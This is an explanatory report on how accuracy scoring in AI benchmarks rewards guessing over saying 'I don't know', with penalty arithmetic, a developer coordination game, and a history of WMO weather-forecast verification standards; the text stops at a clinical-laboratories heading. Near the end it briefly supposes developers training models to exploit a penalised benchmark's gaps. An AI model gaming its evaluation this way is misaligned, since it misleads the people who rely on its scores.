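# Who should set scoring standards for AI evaluations, and how to coordinate the change

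## How AI test scores reward guessing, and why changing them takes coordination

Developers of AI models use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of grading, to compare models. Leaderboards publicly rank models by a headline score, a single number per model that developers also use to advertise new models. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the headline score is usually accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.

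A model that does not know an answer can make one up, or it can abstain by saying something like "I don't know". Accuracy scores count a wrong answer and an abstention both as zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that this helps explain why models still produce hallucinations, which are confident, plausible falsehoods. The arithmetic for a better score is old and simple, but changing the scores is difficult because many separate organisations own them, rival companies compete on them, and nobody has authority over them all.

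### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Under binary grading, a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being correct. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses would earn about three points and state about 997 false birthdays, yet it would rank above a model that always abstains and states none.

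Kalai and colleagues prove in general that abstaining is never the best response, because at least one answer in any finite list of plausible answers has some chance of being right. The same incentive applies to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a database task in which an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as an agent that checked first. Stopping to ask uses up turns and risks leaving the task unfinished.

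The classic remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0, and an error cost L points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That fraction is the confidence threshold, t: the probability of being correct above which answering pays.

| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be correct |
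|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A leaderboard can create the same incentive without negative numbers by giving t points for each abstention and zero for each error. With t = 0.75, this ranks any set of models in the same order as deducting three points for each error and giving zero for each abstention.

### One test, two rankings

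Results on SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the penalty matters. Kalai and colleagues ran two 2025 OpenAI models on it without telling them how errors would count. The penalised scores per 100 questions below follow from their results.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
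| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on accuracy, with 4.6 more correct answers per 100 questions, but it also makes 56 more errors. Any penalty above 4.6/56, or about 0.08 points per error, therefore puts GPT-5-mini ahead. A penalty of 0.08 corresponds to a threshold of under 8%, so the accuracy ranking suits only a user who would rather have an answer with a one-in-thirteen chance of being correct than no answer. OpenAI's 2025 figures, for a version it called GPT-5-thinking-mini, differ somewhat (22% correct and 26% wrong, against 24% and 75% for o4-mini) and put the penalty at which the two models tie even lower, at about 0.04 points per error.

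At L = 1 both models score below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat them. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, found the same when he re-scored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024: always abstaining ranked first at penalties of 1 and 2. This is a sound reason not to trust those models at those stakes, but it doesn't show which of them knows more. He proposes publishing scores across a range of penalties, along with the abstention rate. A model beats always abstaining exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds t. On the figures above, GPT-5-mini does so up to a threshold of 43% and o4-mini up to 21%.

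The size of the penalty also affects which model ranks first. In Ravikumar's re-scoring, OpenAI's o1-preview led the eight models at L = 1 and fell to fifth at L = 2, while Anthropic's Claude-3-sonnet, which had left three-quarters of the questions unanswered, rose from fourth to first. Developers who agree that errors should be penalized still have reason to disagree about how large the penalty should be. They could also object that re-scoring applies a rule the models weren't given. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in each question, a format they call an open rubric.

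Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. OpenAI notes that some systems score close to 100% on SimpleQA, but harder tests and real use include questions whose answers nobody can find, and binary grading still favours guessing on those questions.

### What a scoring standard has to fix

A proposal to "change the scoring" can refer to any of five things, and different organisations may control each of them.

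| Part | What it settles | Bearing on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which tasks the model faces | Matters if some lie beyond its knowledge or have no answer |
| Reference answers | What counts as correct | Indirect: a faulty key turns right answers into errors |
| Scoring rule | Points for correct, wrong and declined answers | Direct: sets the confidence threshold |
| Test conditions | Prompt wording, tools, model settings | Direct where the prompt invites or forbids abstention |
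| Reporting format | Which figures appear, and which one ranks | Direct: an accuracy headline hides errors |

SimpleQA was designed to discourage guessing, but its results are often reported in a way that rewards it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, set it up to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and wrote that an ideal model would not attempt questions on which it lacks confidence. *HalluLens* (2025) describes their single-number metric as an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. GPT-5-mini scores about 23 on that metric and o4-mini about 21. Kalai and colleagues observe that accuracy is often used as SimpleQA's headline result instead, against its designers' intentions. Even the F-score only weakly deters guessing, because an extra guess raises it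 whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the model's current score, or about 12% for GPT-5-mini.

Accurate reference answers matter more when wrong answers lose points. Ravikumar cites a re-annotation of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that found errors in 6.49% of questions on average and in 57% of those on virology. Under binary grading, a model that answers correctly loses one point if the key is wrong. At L = 3 it loses four, because its score on the question drops from +1 to −3.

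The way a test is run can change a model's score by more than the gap between ranked models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, from a research group that runs its own evaluations, explains that choices of prompt, supporting software and model provider make any two scores on one benchmark hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in Epoch's tests, one model scored anywhere from 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on configuration. That six-point range is wider than the 4.6 points separating o4-mini from GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

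Prompt wording can change how often models abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with the threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. These models responded to the explicit option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold, so two leaderboards with identical penalties but different prompts could report very different abstention rates.

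### Abstention, calibration and refusal

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its results. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model needs to be roughly calibrated to apply a threshold well, but a calibration score cannot replace a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that states 0% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if all its answers are wrong, and has the worst possible calibration if they are all correct.

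Benchmark designers can separate the two measurements. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test of factual knowledge, computes calibration error only on the questions a model attempts. Ravikumar points out that this creates a smaller problem, because a model that attempts only questions that are easy for it will look better calibrated for that reason alone. Designers should therefore report the share of questions attempted alongside calibration figures.

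A model that refuses a question for safety reasons, such as how to make a weapon, may still know the answer, so its refusal doesn't show how it handles uncertainty. Ravikumar would leave such refusals to safety benchmarks, because giving credit for them in a knowledge test would mix policy with competence. The grader, often another language model, must therefore distinguish these refusals from admissions of not knowing.

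### The coordination problem

A developer can already train its model to abstain more. Kalai and colleagues measured how abstaining more would affect a model's place on an accuracy leaderboard by having models answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell in all four leading models they tested, but accuracy also fell, by between 3 and 13 percentage points. xAI's Grok 4 had tied with OpenAI's GPT-5 at 49%. If xAI alone had adopted the technique, Grok 4 would have dropped to 36% and into last place, just below Claude Opus 4.5. The ranks are only illustrative, because the comparison used default settings and no tuning. When scoring deducted one point per error, the technique improved all four models' scores.

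A small game can model the incentive. Suppose two equally capable developers, A and B, compete for first place, which is worth 4 units of business, and split those units if they tie. Suppose also that a model with fewer errors earns its developer 1 unit from customers, whatever its rank. Each entry shows A's payoff, then B's.

| Choices | Leaderboard ranks by accuracy | Leaderboard penalises errors |
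|---|---|---|
| Both guess | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A abstains when unsure, B guesses | 1, 4 | 5, 0 |
| A guesses, B abstains when unsure | 4, 1 | 0, 5 |
| Both abstain when unsure | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

When a leaderboard ranks developers by accuracy, A gains one unit by guessing rather than abstaining, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore guess and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both abstained. A private agreement to abstain would be fragile, because either developer could get 4 by breaking it while the other kept it. If the leaderboard penalises errors enough to rank abstaining above guessing, each developer does better by abstaining, and they need no agreement.

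The numbers are invented, but research on leaderboard competition uses the same structure. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models two laboratories racing on one benchmark and assumes that the top model takes a disproportionate share of attention, traffic and contracts. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, let developers divide their investment among several abilities and find that rivals with different strengths can remain different. A company could therefore specialise in reliability, but in their model the return on each ability depends on its weight in the ranking, and investing in an ability with no weight brings expense without any return.

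Developers are trapped only if customers value reliability at less than half the prize for first place. Some developers evidently think it is worth more than that, at least for some products, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it trailed its predecessor on SimpleQA accuracy. Ravikumar concedes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through training, with no change in the benchmarks. However, *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built largely around unanswerable questions, found that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at abstaining. Neither finding establishes how much of the guessing in released models comes from leaderboards. A new scoring rule would mainly affect which models developers release and promote. It would affect training only where the benchmark is also used as training material.

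Leaderboard owners also take a risk if they adopt a penalty for wrong answers alone. Their new scores can't be compared with their past scores or with the figures in developers' announcements, and any developer that drops in rank can advertise its position on another leaderboard. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, call benchmarks the field's primary coordination device and find that influence over them is highly concentrated. Three institutions held nearly half of it, by a measure based on citations and software-site popularity. In their simulation, popular benchmarks attract still more users, which favours incumbents over a newcomer with better scoring. But even a low rate of new benchmarks broke up the concentration, which suggests that incumbents can lose users too. The simulation doesn't show whether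 real leaderboards that adopted a penalty lost readers. Concentration could also make the change easier, because a change at a few prominent leaderboards would reach most of the field.

Weather services, clinical laboratories and the makers of blood-sugar tests have moved onto common measures of accuracy, and computer-hardware companies onto common measures of speed. AI researchers, leaderboard owners and governments are now making their own attempts. Four questions bring out what each arrangement depends on:

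- Who decides? Somebody has to choose the value of L, and that choice moves companies up and down the ranking.
- What compels rivals to comply? It might be law, a customer's demand, a condition of membership, or only the wish not to be missing from the table.
- Who holds the reference data? Whoever keeps the questions and the answer key can check results independently, and can also leak or misjudge them.
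- How is the switch made? Ravikumar suggests publishing new scores next to the old ones for a time. Such a parallel run lets users compare past results with new ones and gives developers time to retrain before the new number decides their rank.

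## Weather forecasts: the World Meteorological Organization's common verification scores

In meteorology, verification means comparing forecasts with what happened. The centres that run global weather models compare them using scores they agree on through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate. Between 2009 and 2012, they revised the scores while continuing to exchange results, which is roughly what AI leaderboards would have to do. Forecasters had learned long before then that simply counting correct answers can reward the wrong behaviour.

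### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into one table.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
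| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley scored his tornado forecasts by the share that were correct, which was (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who wrote "no tornado" every time would have scored 2,752/2,803, or 98.2%. That forecaster would have missed all 51 tornadoes. Finley predicted 28 of them, though 72 of his 100 warnings were false alarms.

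Accuracy favours a tornado forecaster who never issues a warning, whereas on AI benchmarks it has the opposite effect and favours a language model that always answers. The cause is similar, because both scores give equal weight to outcomes that matter very differently to the user.

Within six months Gilbert, the philosopher Charles Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had all proposed replacements.

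| Score | What it measures | Finley | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's accuracy | Share of all forecasts that were correct | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| Gilbert's first score | Correct warnings, as a share of all occasions with a warning or a tornado | 0.228 | 0 |
| Gilbert's second score | The same, after subtracting warnings that would be correct by chance | 0.216 | 0 |
| Peirce's score | Share of tornadoes forecast, minus the share of tornado-free occasions with a false alarm | 0.523 | 0 |
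| Doolittle's score | Strength of the connection between forecasts and tornadoes, beyond chance | 0.142 | Undefined |

Gilbert calculated that 100 warnings issued at random would have correctly predicted about 1.8 tornadoes (100 × 51/2,803), so he gave Finley no credit for that many correct warnings. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random forecaster had made the rest, and he used the infallible forecaster's share as the score. Doolittle showed that his own measure gives a perfect score to a forecaster who is wrong every time.

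The new scores removed the reward for never warning, but they gave very different ratings of Finley's forecasts. His 72 false alarms barely lower Peirce's score, because Peirce divided them by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado. In Gilbert's scores, each false alarm counts in full. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian research centre, lists still more scores based on the same four numbers, including one that shows a 36% improvement over chance.

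Murphy found that meteorologists had rediscovered these measures at least once over the following century and still used them widely in the 1990s, but none had replaced the others. Mathematics could rule out a score that rewards giving the same forecast every day, but the choice among the rest depends on how much harm a missed tornado does compared with a false alarm, so somebody had to choose a common score. Peirce seems to have understood that the choice depends on the consequences of each error, since his short paper also included a formula for the average profit per forecast.

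### Brier's score for probabilities

Forecasters can show how sure they are by giving a probability of rain instead of saying only "rain" or "no rain". In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system" because they often found it easier to predict how a forecast would affect their score than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to say anything but what they believed.

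His score compares the probability that a forecaster gave to each possible outcome with 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. It squares the differences, adds them up for each forecast and averages over all n forecasts:

P = (1/n) Σ (stated probability − outcome)².

Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible result. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. Her expected scores for an honest and an exaggerated forecast are:

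- Stating 70%: 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42
- Stating 100%: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.60

A lower Brier score is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states f, her expected score is 2(f − p)² + 2p(1 − p). She controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p, so she gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Some plausible rules lack it. If Brier had added up the absolute differences instead of their squares, a forecaster who believed the probability was 70% would expect a score of 0.84 for stating 70% and 0.60 for stating 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate.

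To score well, a forecaster must distinguish wet days from dry ones as well as report probabilities honestly. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Stating 30% every day would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19 (lower is better).

The error penalty for AI benchmarks is also meant to reward honesty, but it reveals only whether a model's confidence is above the threshold t. Brier's score is calculated from the confidence itself, so nobody has to pick a threshold. It still contains a judgement about stakes, because squaring the difference between confidence and outcome is equivalent to averaging over every threshold from 0 to 100% with equal weight.

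Some Weather Bureau forecasters disliked the Brier score at first. Brier put this down partly to misunderstanding and partly to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could predict rain with confidence. The score survived, and the US National Weather Service used a slightly modified version, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988). A national service can decide for itself which score to use because it employs the forecasters it scores, but comparing models from different countries requires an agreement between those countries.

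### How the WMO makes and enforces its rules

The WMO's standard for comparing global models mostly covers deterministic forecasts, in which one run of a model gives one future state of the atmosphere. Its main score is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Forecasting centres calculate it for quantities such as temperature, wind and pressure at set heights, over set regions of the world.

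Several bodies share the work. The table follows the draft rules in WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification Final Report* (2012).

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| Coordination Group on Forecast Verification, a small expert group | Proposes changes and monitors compliance |
| Commission for Basic Systems, a technical commission | Approves proposals and receives reports on compliance |
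| Executive Council or Congress of WMO members | Takes the final decision |
| Lead Centre | Collects, checks, archives and displays the scores |
| Forecasting centres | Calculate scores for their own forecasts and submit them every month |

Most of the experts work for the organisations whose forecasts they are learning to compare. Eight people attended the group's January 2011 meeting. Two came from the WMO secretariat, and the other six came from weather organisations in Canada, Japan, Tanzania and the United Kingdom and from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body. These experts know how scores behave in practice, and the rules they write apply to their own employers. The commission and Congress then give the rules an authority that the experts lack on their own.

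Congress's decisions go into a manual that is part of the WMO's technical regulations. The manual lists mandatory scores, which every participating centre "shall" provide, and recommended scores, which centres should provide if they can. Members can try out a score by recommending it before they require it. In 2012, for example, the manual recommended scores for relative humidity at one height, and the draft of its successor made humidity scores mandatory at two heights.

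The draft sets no penalty for a centre that sends nothing. The Lead Centre contacts a centre whose data are missing or look suspect, every centre reports once a year on how it has applied the rules, and the expert group reports on compliance to the commission. Centres also have their own reasons to take part, since the comparison helps them find weaknesses in their models, and a gap in a chart that their peers consult would presumably embarrass them. Most are public services that depend on one another's observations. AI companies competing for customers would have more to gain from leaving out a bad score, so the same light enforcement might not be enough to make them comply.

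Weather services also have an unusually good answer key, because the weather used to check a forecast hasn't happened yet when the forecast is made and so can't be leaked. Clinical laboratories, by contrast, are tested with blind samples that an organiser has to prepare and keep secret. The weakness is that each weather centre scores its own forecasts. When the expert group reviewed the rules, it found that two centres can follow the same formula and still produce scores that are not comparable.

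### What the 2009–2012 revision changed

The rules for scoring forecasts of the upper air were many years old when a WMO planning team proposed the expert group in 2008. The commission endorsed the idea in 2009 and asked for a review. The group drafted new rules that year, the commission endorsed them in November 2010, and the WMO Congress approved them in 2011. According to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*, the same Congress created the Lead Centre and chose ECMWF to run it.

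Richardson and Mittermaier (2011), in *The importance of standardised verification procedures for inter-comparison of global NWP model*, explained to other meteorologists what had gone wrong. Richardson chaired the expert group and worked at ECMWF. Centres were supposed to check forecasts against an agreed list of weather-balloon stations, but some had used out-of-date lists. They also converted their forecasts to the common grid in different ways and had no common definition of normal weather. Some had made errors. To show the effect of an out-of-date list, Richardson and Mittermaier scored the same ECMWF forecasts from the summer of 2008 with both the 2000 and 2008 station lists and compared the results.

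| Part of the rules | Old practice | New rule | What it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid for scoring | Points 2.5 degrees apart | Points 1.5 degrees apart | Scores ignored detail that newer models could predict |
| Interpolation | Each centre's own method | One defined method | Some methods smoothed forecasts more than others |
| Climatology | Each centre's own | One shared data set | Centres measured unusual weather from different baselines |
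| Forecast activity | No standard measure | Recommended measures of variability | A low error could conceal an overly smooth forecast |
| Reporting | Monthly averages | Daily scores | Nobody could tell whether a small lead was due to chance |

The spacing of the points at which models calculate the weather varies from model to model, so each centre has to convert its forecast to a common grid before scoring it. A grid spacing of 2.5 degrees is about 280 km at the equator, and 1.5 degrees is about 170 km. The group chose a coarser grid than the best models allowed because it also had to consider centres with coarser models, the computing required, and the need to compare new forecasts with old ones.

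If a centre averaged neighbouring points when converting its forecast to the 1.5-degree grid, it would smooth the forecast, which tends to lower the squared error. Two equally good forecasts could therefore get different scores. The new interpolation method keeps features that the grid can represent and adds no further smoothing. When centres check forecasts against weather balloon measurements, they use the model's nearest grid point.

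**Climatology.** One of the mandatory scores, the anomaly correlation, measures whether a model predicts departures from normal weather in the right places. The score depends on the climatology, the baseline that defines normal weather. If a centre's baseline is too cold for a region, both the forecast and the actual weather will look unusually warm there, and the correlation can rise even though the forecast is no better. Richardson and Mittermaier compared three models using a climatology from the 1980s and a newer one, and reported that the choice could greatly affect scores. All centres now had to use a climatology that ECMWF supplied from its reconstruction of past weather.

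The new activity measures show how much a forecast varies from place to place and how far it departs from normal, alongside the same figures for the real atmosphere. If a forecast varies much less than the real weather, its low error may come from predicting values close to the average.

With daily scores, the Lead Centre could calculate every monthly average in the same way. Different methods give different results. If a centre has errors of 2 and 4 on two days, the plain average is 3, but averaging the squares and taking the square root gives 3.16. The Lead Centre could also recalculate each score on many random selections of days, a technique called bootstrapping, to see whether one centre's lead over another was larger than chance would produce.

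Four of these changes made results easier to compare or interpret without altering what the centres were trying to predict. An AI equivalent would be agreeing on prompts, answer keys and how to report abstentions. Changing the error penalty is harder to agree on, because it alters which behaviour scores best.

The arrangement also gave a great deal of responsibility to one competitor, since ECMWF, which produces forecasts itself, now held the common baseline and published everyone's results. It had volunteered, and the commission checked its offer against a written list of duties. The manual set out the formulas, and the other centres could download one another's figures, which limited ECMWF's discretion. A comparable step in AI would be for Google or OpenAI to run the leaderboard under rules it could not change alone.

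### The switch from old scores to new

WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification Final Report* (2011) sets out the plan for the transition. The first four centres, those of Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and ECMWF, were to start sending files in the new format by June 2011. The old exchange of monthly averages by email would continue alongside the new one until December "or later".

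The centres also studied how much the new rules changed their scores. ECMWF calculated results under both sets of rules, Canada's centre tested different interpolation methods, and Japan's tested the change of climatology. These tests let them separate real improvements in a forecast from changes in score caused by the new rules.

At first, people needed a password to see the charts on the Lead Centre's website. The group left open whether the public would ever get access, and in 2012 it recommended opening the site to all WMO members. Restricted access let centres look for mistakes before a wider audience began comparing the centres. Similar restrictions would be harder to arrange for AI models, which outsiders can often test for themselves.

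The switch took longer than planned. In May 2012 the group listed the progress of 14 centres:

| Progress by May 2012 | Centres |
|---|---|
| New scores fully in operation | ECMWF |
| Partly in operation | Canada, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Start planned for later in 2012 | Six centres, including those of Australia, France and Japan |
| No date given | Four centres, including those of China and Germany |

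ECMWF was also the only centre routinely producing scores in the new file format, 11 months after all four centres in the first group were due to start. The four were public bodies that had helped write the rules and had no evident objection to them. A fixed three-month overlap on an AI leaderboard might therefore be too short for developers, although re-scoring saved answers is much less work than rebuilding a weather centre's software.

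The group treated rainfall more cautiously. The WMO had no standard score for weather at ground level, and ECMWF's member states wanted one headline figure for long-term progress. They chose 24-hour rainfall, and ECMWF developed a score called SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space). It sorts rainfall into categories based on each station's own climate, so a wet day in a desert counts differently from one in a rainforest. An equitable score avoids Finley's problem because it gives no advantage to a forecaster who always predicts the same thing.

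The group tried SEEPS for a year alongside other rain scores, with the results behind the password, before deciding whether to recommend it for the manual. For the trial, centres sent their rain forecasts to ECMWF, which scored them. By May 2012 ECMWF had scored the American, British and Japanese models as well as its own, and members of the group had published a comparison. The group still asked for more research before setting a standard for ground-level weather.

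### What the centres still did differently

Every centre had to use the same list of balloon stations, but the readings they used could differ. Instruments fail, so each centre discards readings that its own system rejects and may correct others for known biases. In 2011 the group found "no simple solution" that would exclude bad data and still have every centre use identical observations. The first four centres exchanged lists of the stations they had used over five days, and Japan's centre studied how the differences affected scores. The group decided five days was too short and asked for at least a month each in summer and winter.

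A second problem is that a centre's own model can bias the data used to score its forecasts. Balloons don't cover the whole globe, so centres also score forecasts against an analysis, a best estimate of the atmosphere at a given moment. A centre makes one by combining observations with a recent forecast from its own model. If that model runs too warm over the Pacific, the analysis may be too warm there as well, and the centre's forecasts will look better than they are. The 2012 draft still told each centre to use its own analysis.

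Britain's and Japan's centres measured how much the choice of analysis affected the scores, and the group decided to publish summaries on the Lead Centre's site so that readers could allow for it. The problem remained 14 years after the revision, when WMO's *Workshop* (2025) announcement listed the "incestuousness of verification against own analysis" among its topics. A close parallel in AI benchmarks is a developer using its own model to grade its models' answers.

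### Where one set of scores does not fit

National weather services reasonably object to fixed global scores because their users care about a particular valley or coast, and often about rare events. WMO acknowledged in 2011 that the standard scores were designed mainly for global models. A grid with points 170 km apart cannot show whether a model puts a thunderstorm over the right town. Wind and temperature near the ground also depend heavily on hills and coastlines. The group concluded that it needed more research before giving any guidance on severe weather.

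Its answer was to keep the common scores narrow and encourage local tests alongside them. It suggested that services with enough data and skill should check the global models for their own regions and report the results to the global centres. Other services could get forecasts for selected places from the centres, or send them observations to use. The objection is therefore correct about what the scores measure, but it is more an argument against using them for every purpose than against having them. Users in medicine and creative writing differ in how much error they can tolerate, so they would have similar complaints about an AI benchmark with one error penalty.

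Probability forecasts need different measures as well. WMO's *Forecast Verifications* lists separate Lead Centres for single forecasts, for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of outcomes, and for long-range forecasts. Forecasts for a coming season can usually offer only probabilities, and the WMO's long-range standard requires reliability diagrams, which plot the stated probability against how often the event occurred. Brier had published the same kind of comparison for 85 rain forecasts:

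| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

These forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but they were badly overconfident. When they gave rain a chance of at least 80%, it rained only half the time. They could correct this by lowering their probabilities, but a single score would have hidden the pattern. Brier also warned that a good match in such a table doesn't make forecasts useful, since a forecaster can achieve it by always staying close to the average. The long-range standard shows that a common rule can require a calibration plot as well as a score. AI leaderboards could require both for models that state their confidence.

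### Machine-learning models that train on the score

Traditional weather models calculate forecasts from the laws of physics, and centres score them afterwards. Many machine-learning models instead learn from past weather by reducing the same error that centres later use to score them. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) warns that the choice of score can therefore shape a model's behaviour.

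Squared error encourages such models to blur their forecasts. Suppose that a storm will bring 10 mm of rain to one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast of 10 mm for one town and none for the other has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, or 100 on average. When it is wrong, the error counts both the rain that didn't fall and the rain it missed, which meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast of 5 mm for both towns always has a total squared error of 50, so it scores better on average even though it describes weather that cannot happen.

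Brier's score relies on the same mathematics. Squared error rewards a forecaster for stating the average of the possible outcomes. When the outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, that average is the honest probability of rain, but when the outcome is a map of a storm, the average shows a weak storm spread over all the places it might go.

The WMO's Working Group on Numerical Experimentation started the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP) in late 2024 to compare physical models, machine-learning models and hybrids. In the hybrids, a physical model follows a machine-learning model's large-scale forecast. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and first results. Each model makes 122 ten-day forecasts, starting every third day of 2024. The organisers chose that year because many of the machine-learning models had trained on weather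 up to 2022, and testing them on weather they had already trained on would have given them an unfair advantage.

Contributors deliver their forecasts on a common grid of 0.25 degrees, far finer than the grid for the standard scores. In one set of runs each centre starts from its own analysis, and in another all start from ECMWF's. By July 2026 the archive held 42 sets of forecasts from 11 institutions. The organisers accept new entries but don't allow changes to old ones. To avoid judging a model only against its own centre's analysis, they score every model against analyses from five centres, weighted equally.

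The first results, for temperature about 5.5 km up and winds at about 10 km, show how a squared-error ranking can mislead:

| Models | Temperature error | Realism of the winds |
|---|---|---|
| China's machine-learning model | Lowest of all after day 7 | Too little variation even at scales of about 8,000 km |
| Germany's machine-learning model | Grew faster than its rivals' | Most detail of any machine-learning model |
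| Hybrid models | 0.1–0.2 °C worse than the machine-learning models that guide them | Close to physical models |

Every machine-learning model lost too much variation at scales below about 2,000 km. A leaderboard that ranked by error alone would put the Chinese model first for second-week forecasts, but McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute its advantage to suppressing features it could not predict. They consider good standard scores necessary but not sufficient for such models. The activity measures that the WMO recommended in 2011 could already have indicated the problem, since they compare a forecast's variability with the atmosphere's.

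All the physical models improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis, its estimate of the current weather, and Germany's became indistinguishable from ECMWF's own. Part of ECMWF's usual lead over other physical models therefore comes from its analysis. The result is less clear for machine-learning models, because several had trained on ECMWF data and might do better when started from similar data.

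The project's teams are now developing further tests, including some that check for impossible output, such as negative rainfall, and others in which working meteorologists judge rain forecasts without knowing which model made them. The WMO expects the project to support future standards but has not yet turned these findings into mandatory scores. AI developers who trained directly on a penalised benchmark could similarly exploit its gaps, for example by abstaining whenever a question looked unusual. A second measure that nobody trains on would help expose this.

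### Companies outside the WMO

The WMO addresses its regulations to its member states and territories, but machine learning has brought companies into a field that public services used to dominate. All 11 institutions that had contributed forecasts to WP-MIP by July 2026 were public bodies. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues say they would welcome entries from companies and universities.

Companies can publish their own comparisons instead. WindBorne, which sells forecasts, compares its model with ECMWF's and uses an ECMWF reconstruction of past weather as the truth. That reference is standard in the field, but the company still decides which results to display. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, point out that anyone who supplies forecasts, public or private, has a reason to overrate them and can do so even with objective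 scores by choosing favourable variables and periods.

The paper suggests that scientists should lead the work on common tests, because companies have no obvious financial reason to build public ones. Participants in a 2024 workshop that the paper draws on could not agree whether funders and large institutions should organise this or whether a few volunteers should begin and hope that others follow. The paper also leaves open whether it is circular to train and grade a model on the same score, and whether grading it on a different one would be unfair.

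ECMWF has had more success attracting companies with the AI Weather Quest, an open contest to forecast the weather several weeks ahead. ECMWF publishes the entrants' scores on leaderboards. ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* mentions one team from Microsoft, Harvard, MIT and other institutions, and another from China's weather service and Fudan University. ECMWF's *The AI Weather Quest* reports that 39 models forecast every required quantity throughout a 13-week period, and that about half of them relied on data alone.

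The contest has also had to change its rules while people were competing. ECMWF's *Newsletter #188* announced regional scores, labels for each type of model and earlier publication of forecasts. The existing scores would stay available during a bridge period from September to November 2026. ECMWF could set that timetable without a vote in Congress because it owns the contest and companies are free to enter or leave.

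## Clinical laboratories: proficiency testing with blind samples

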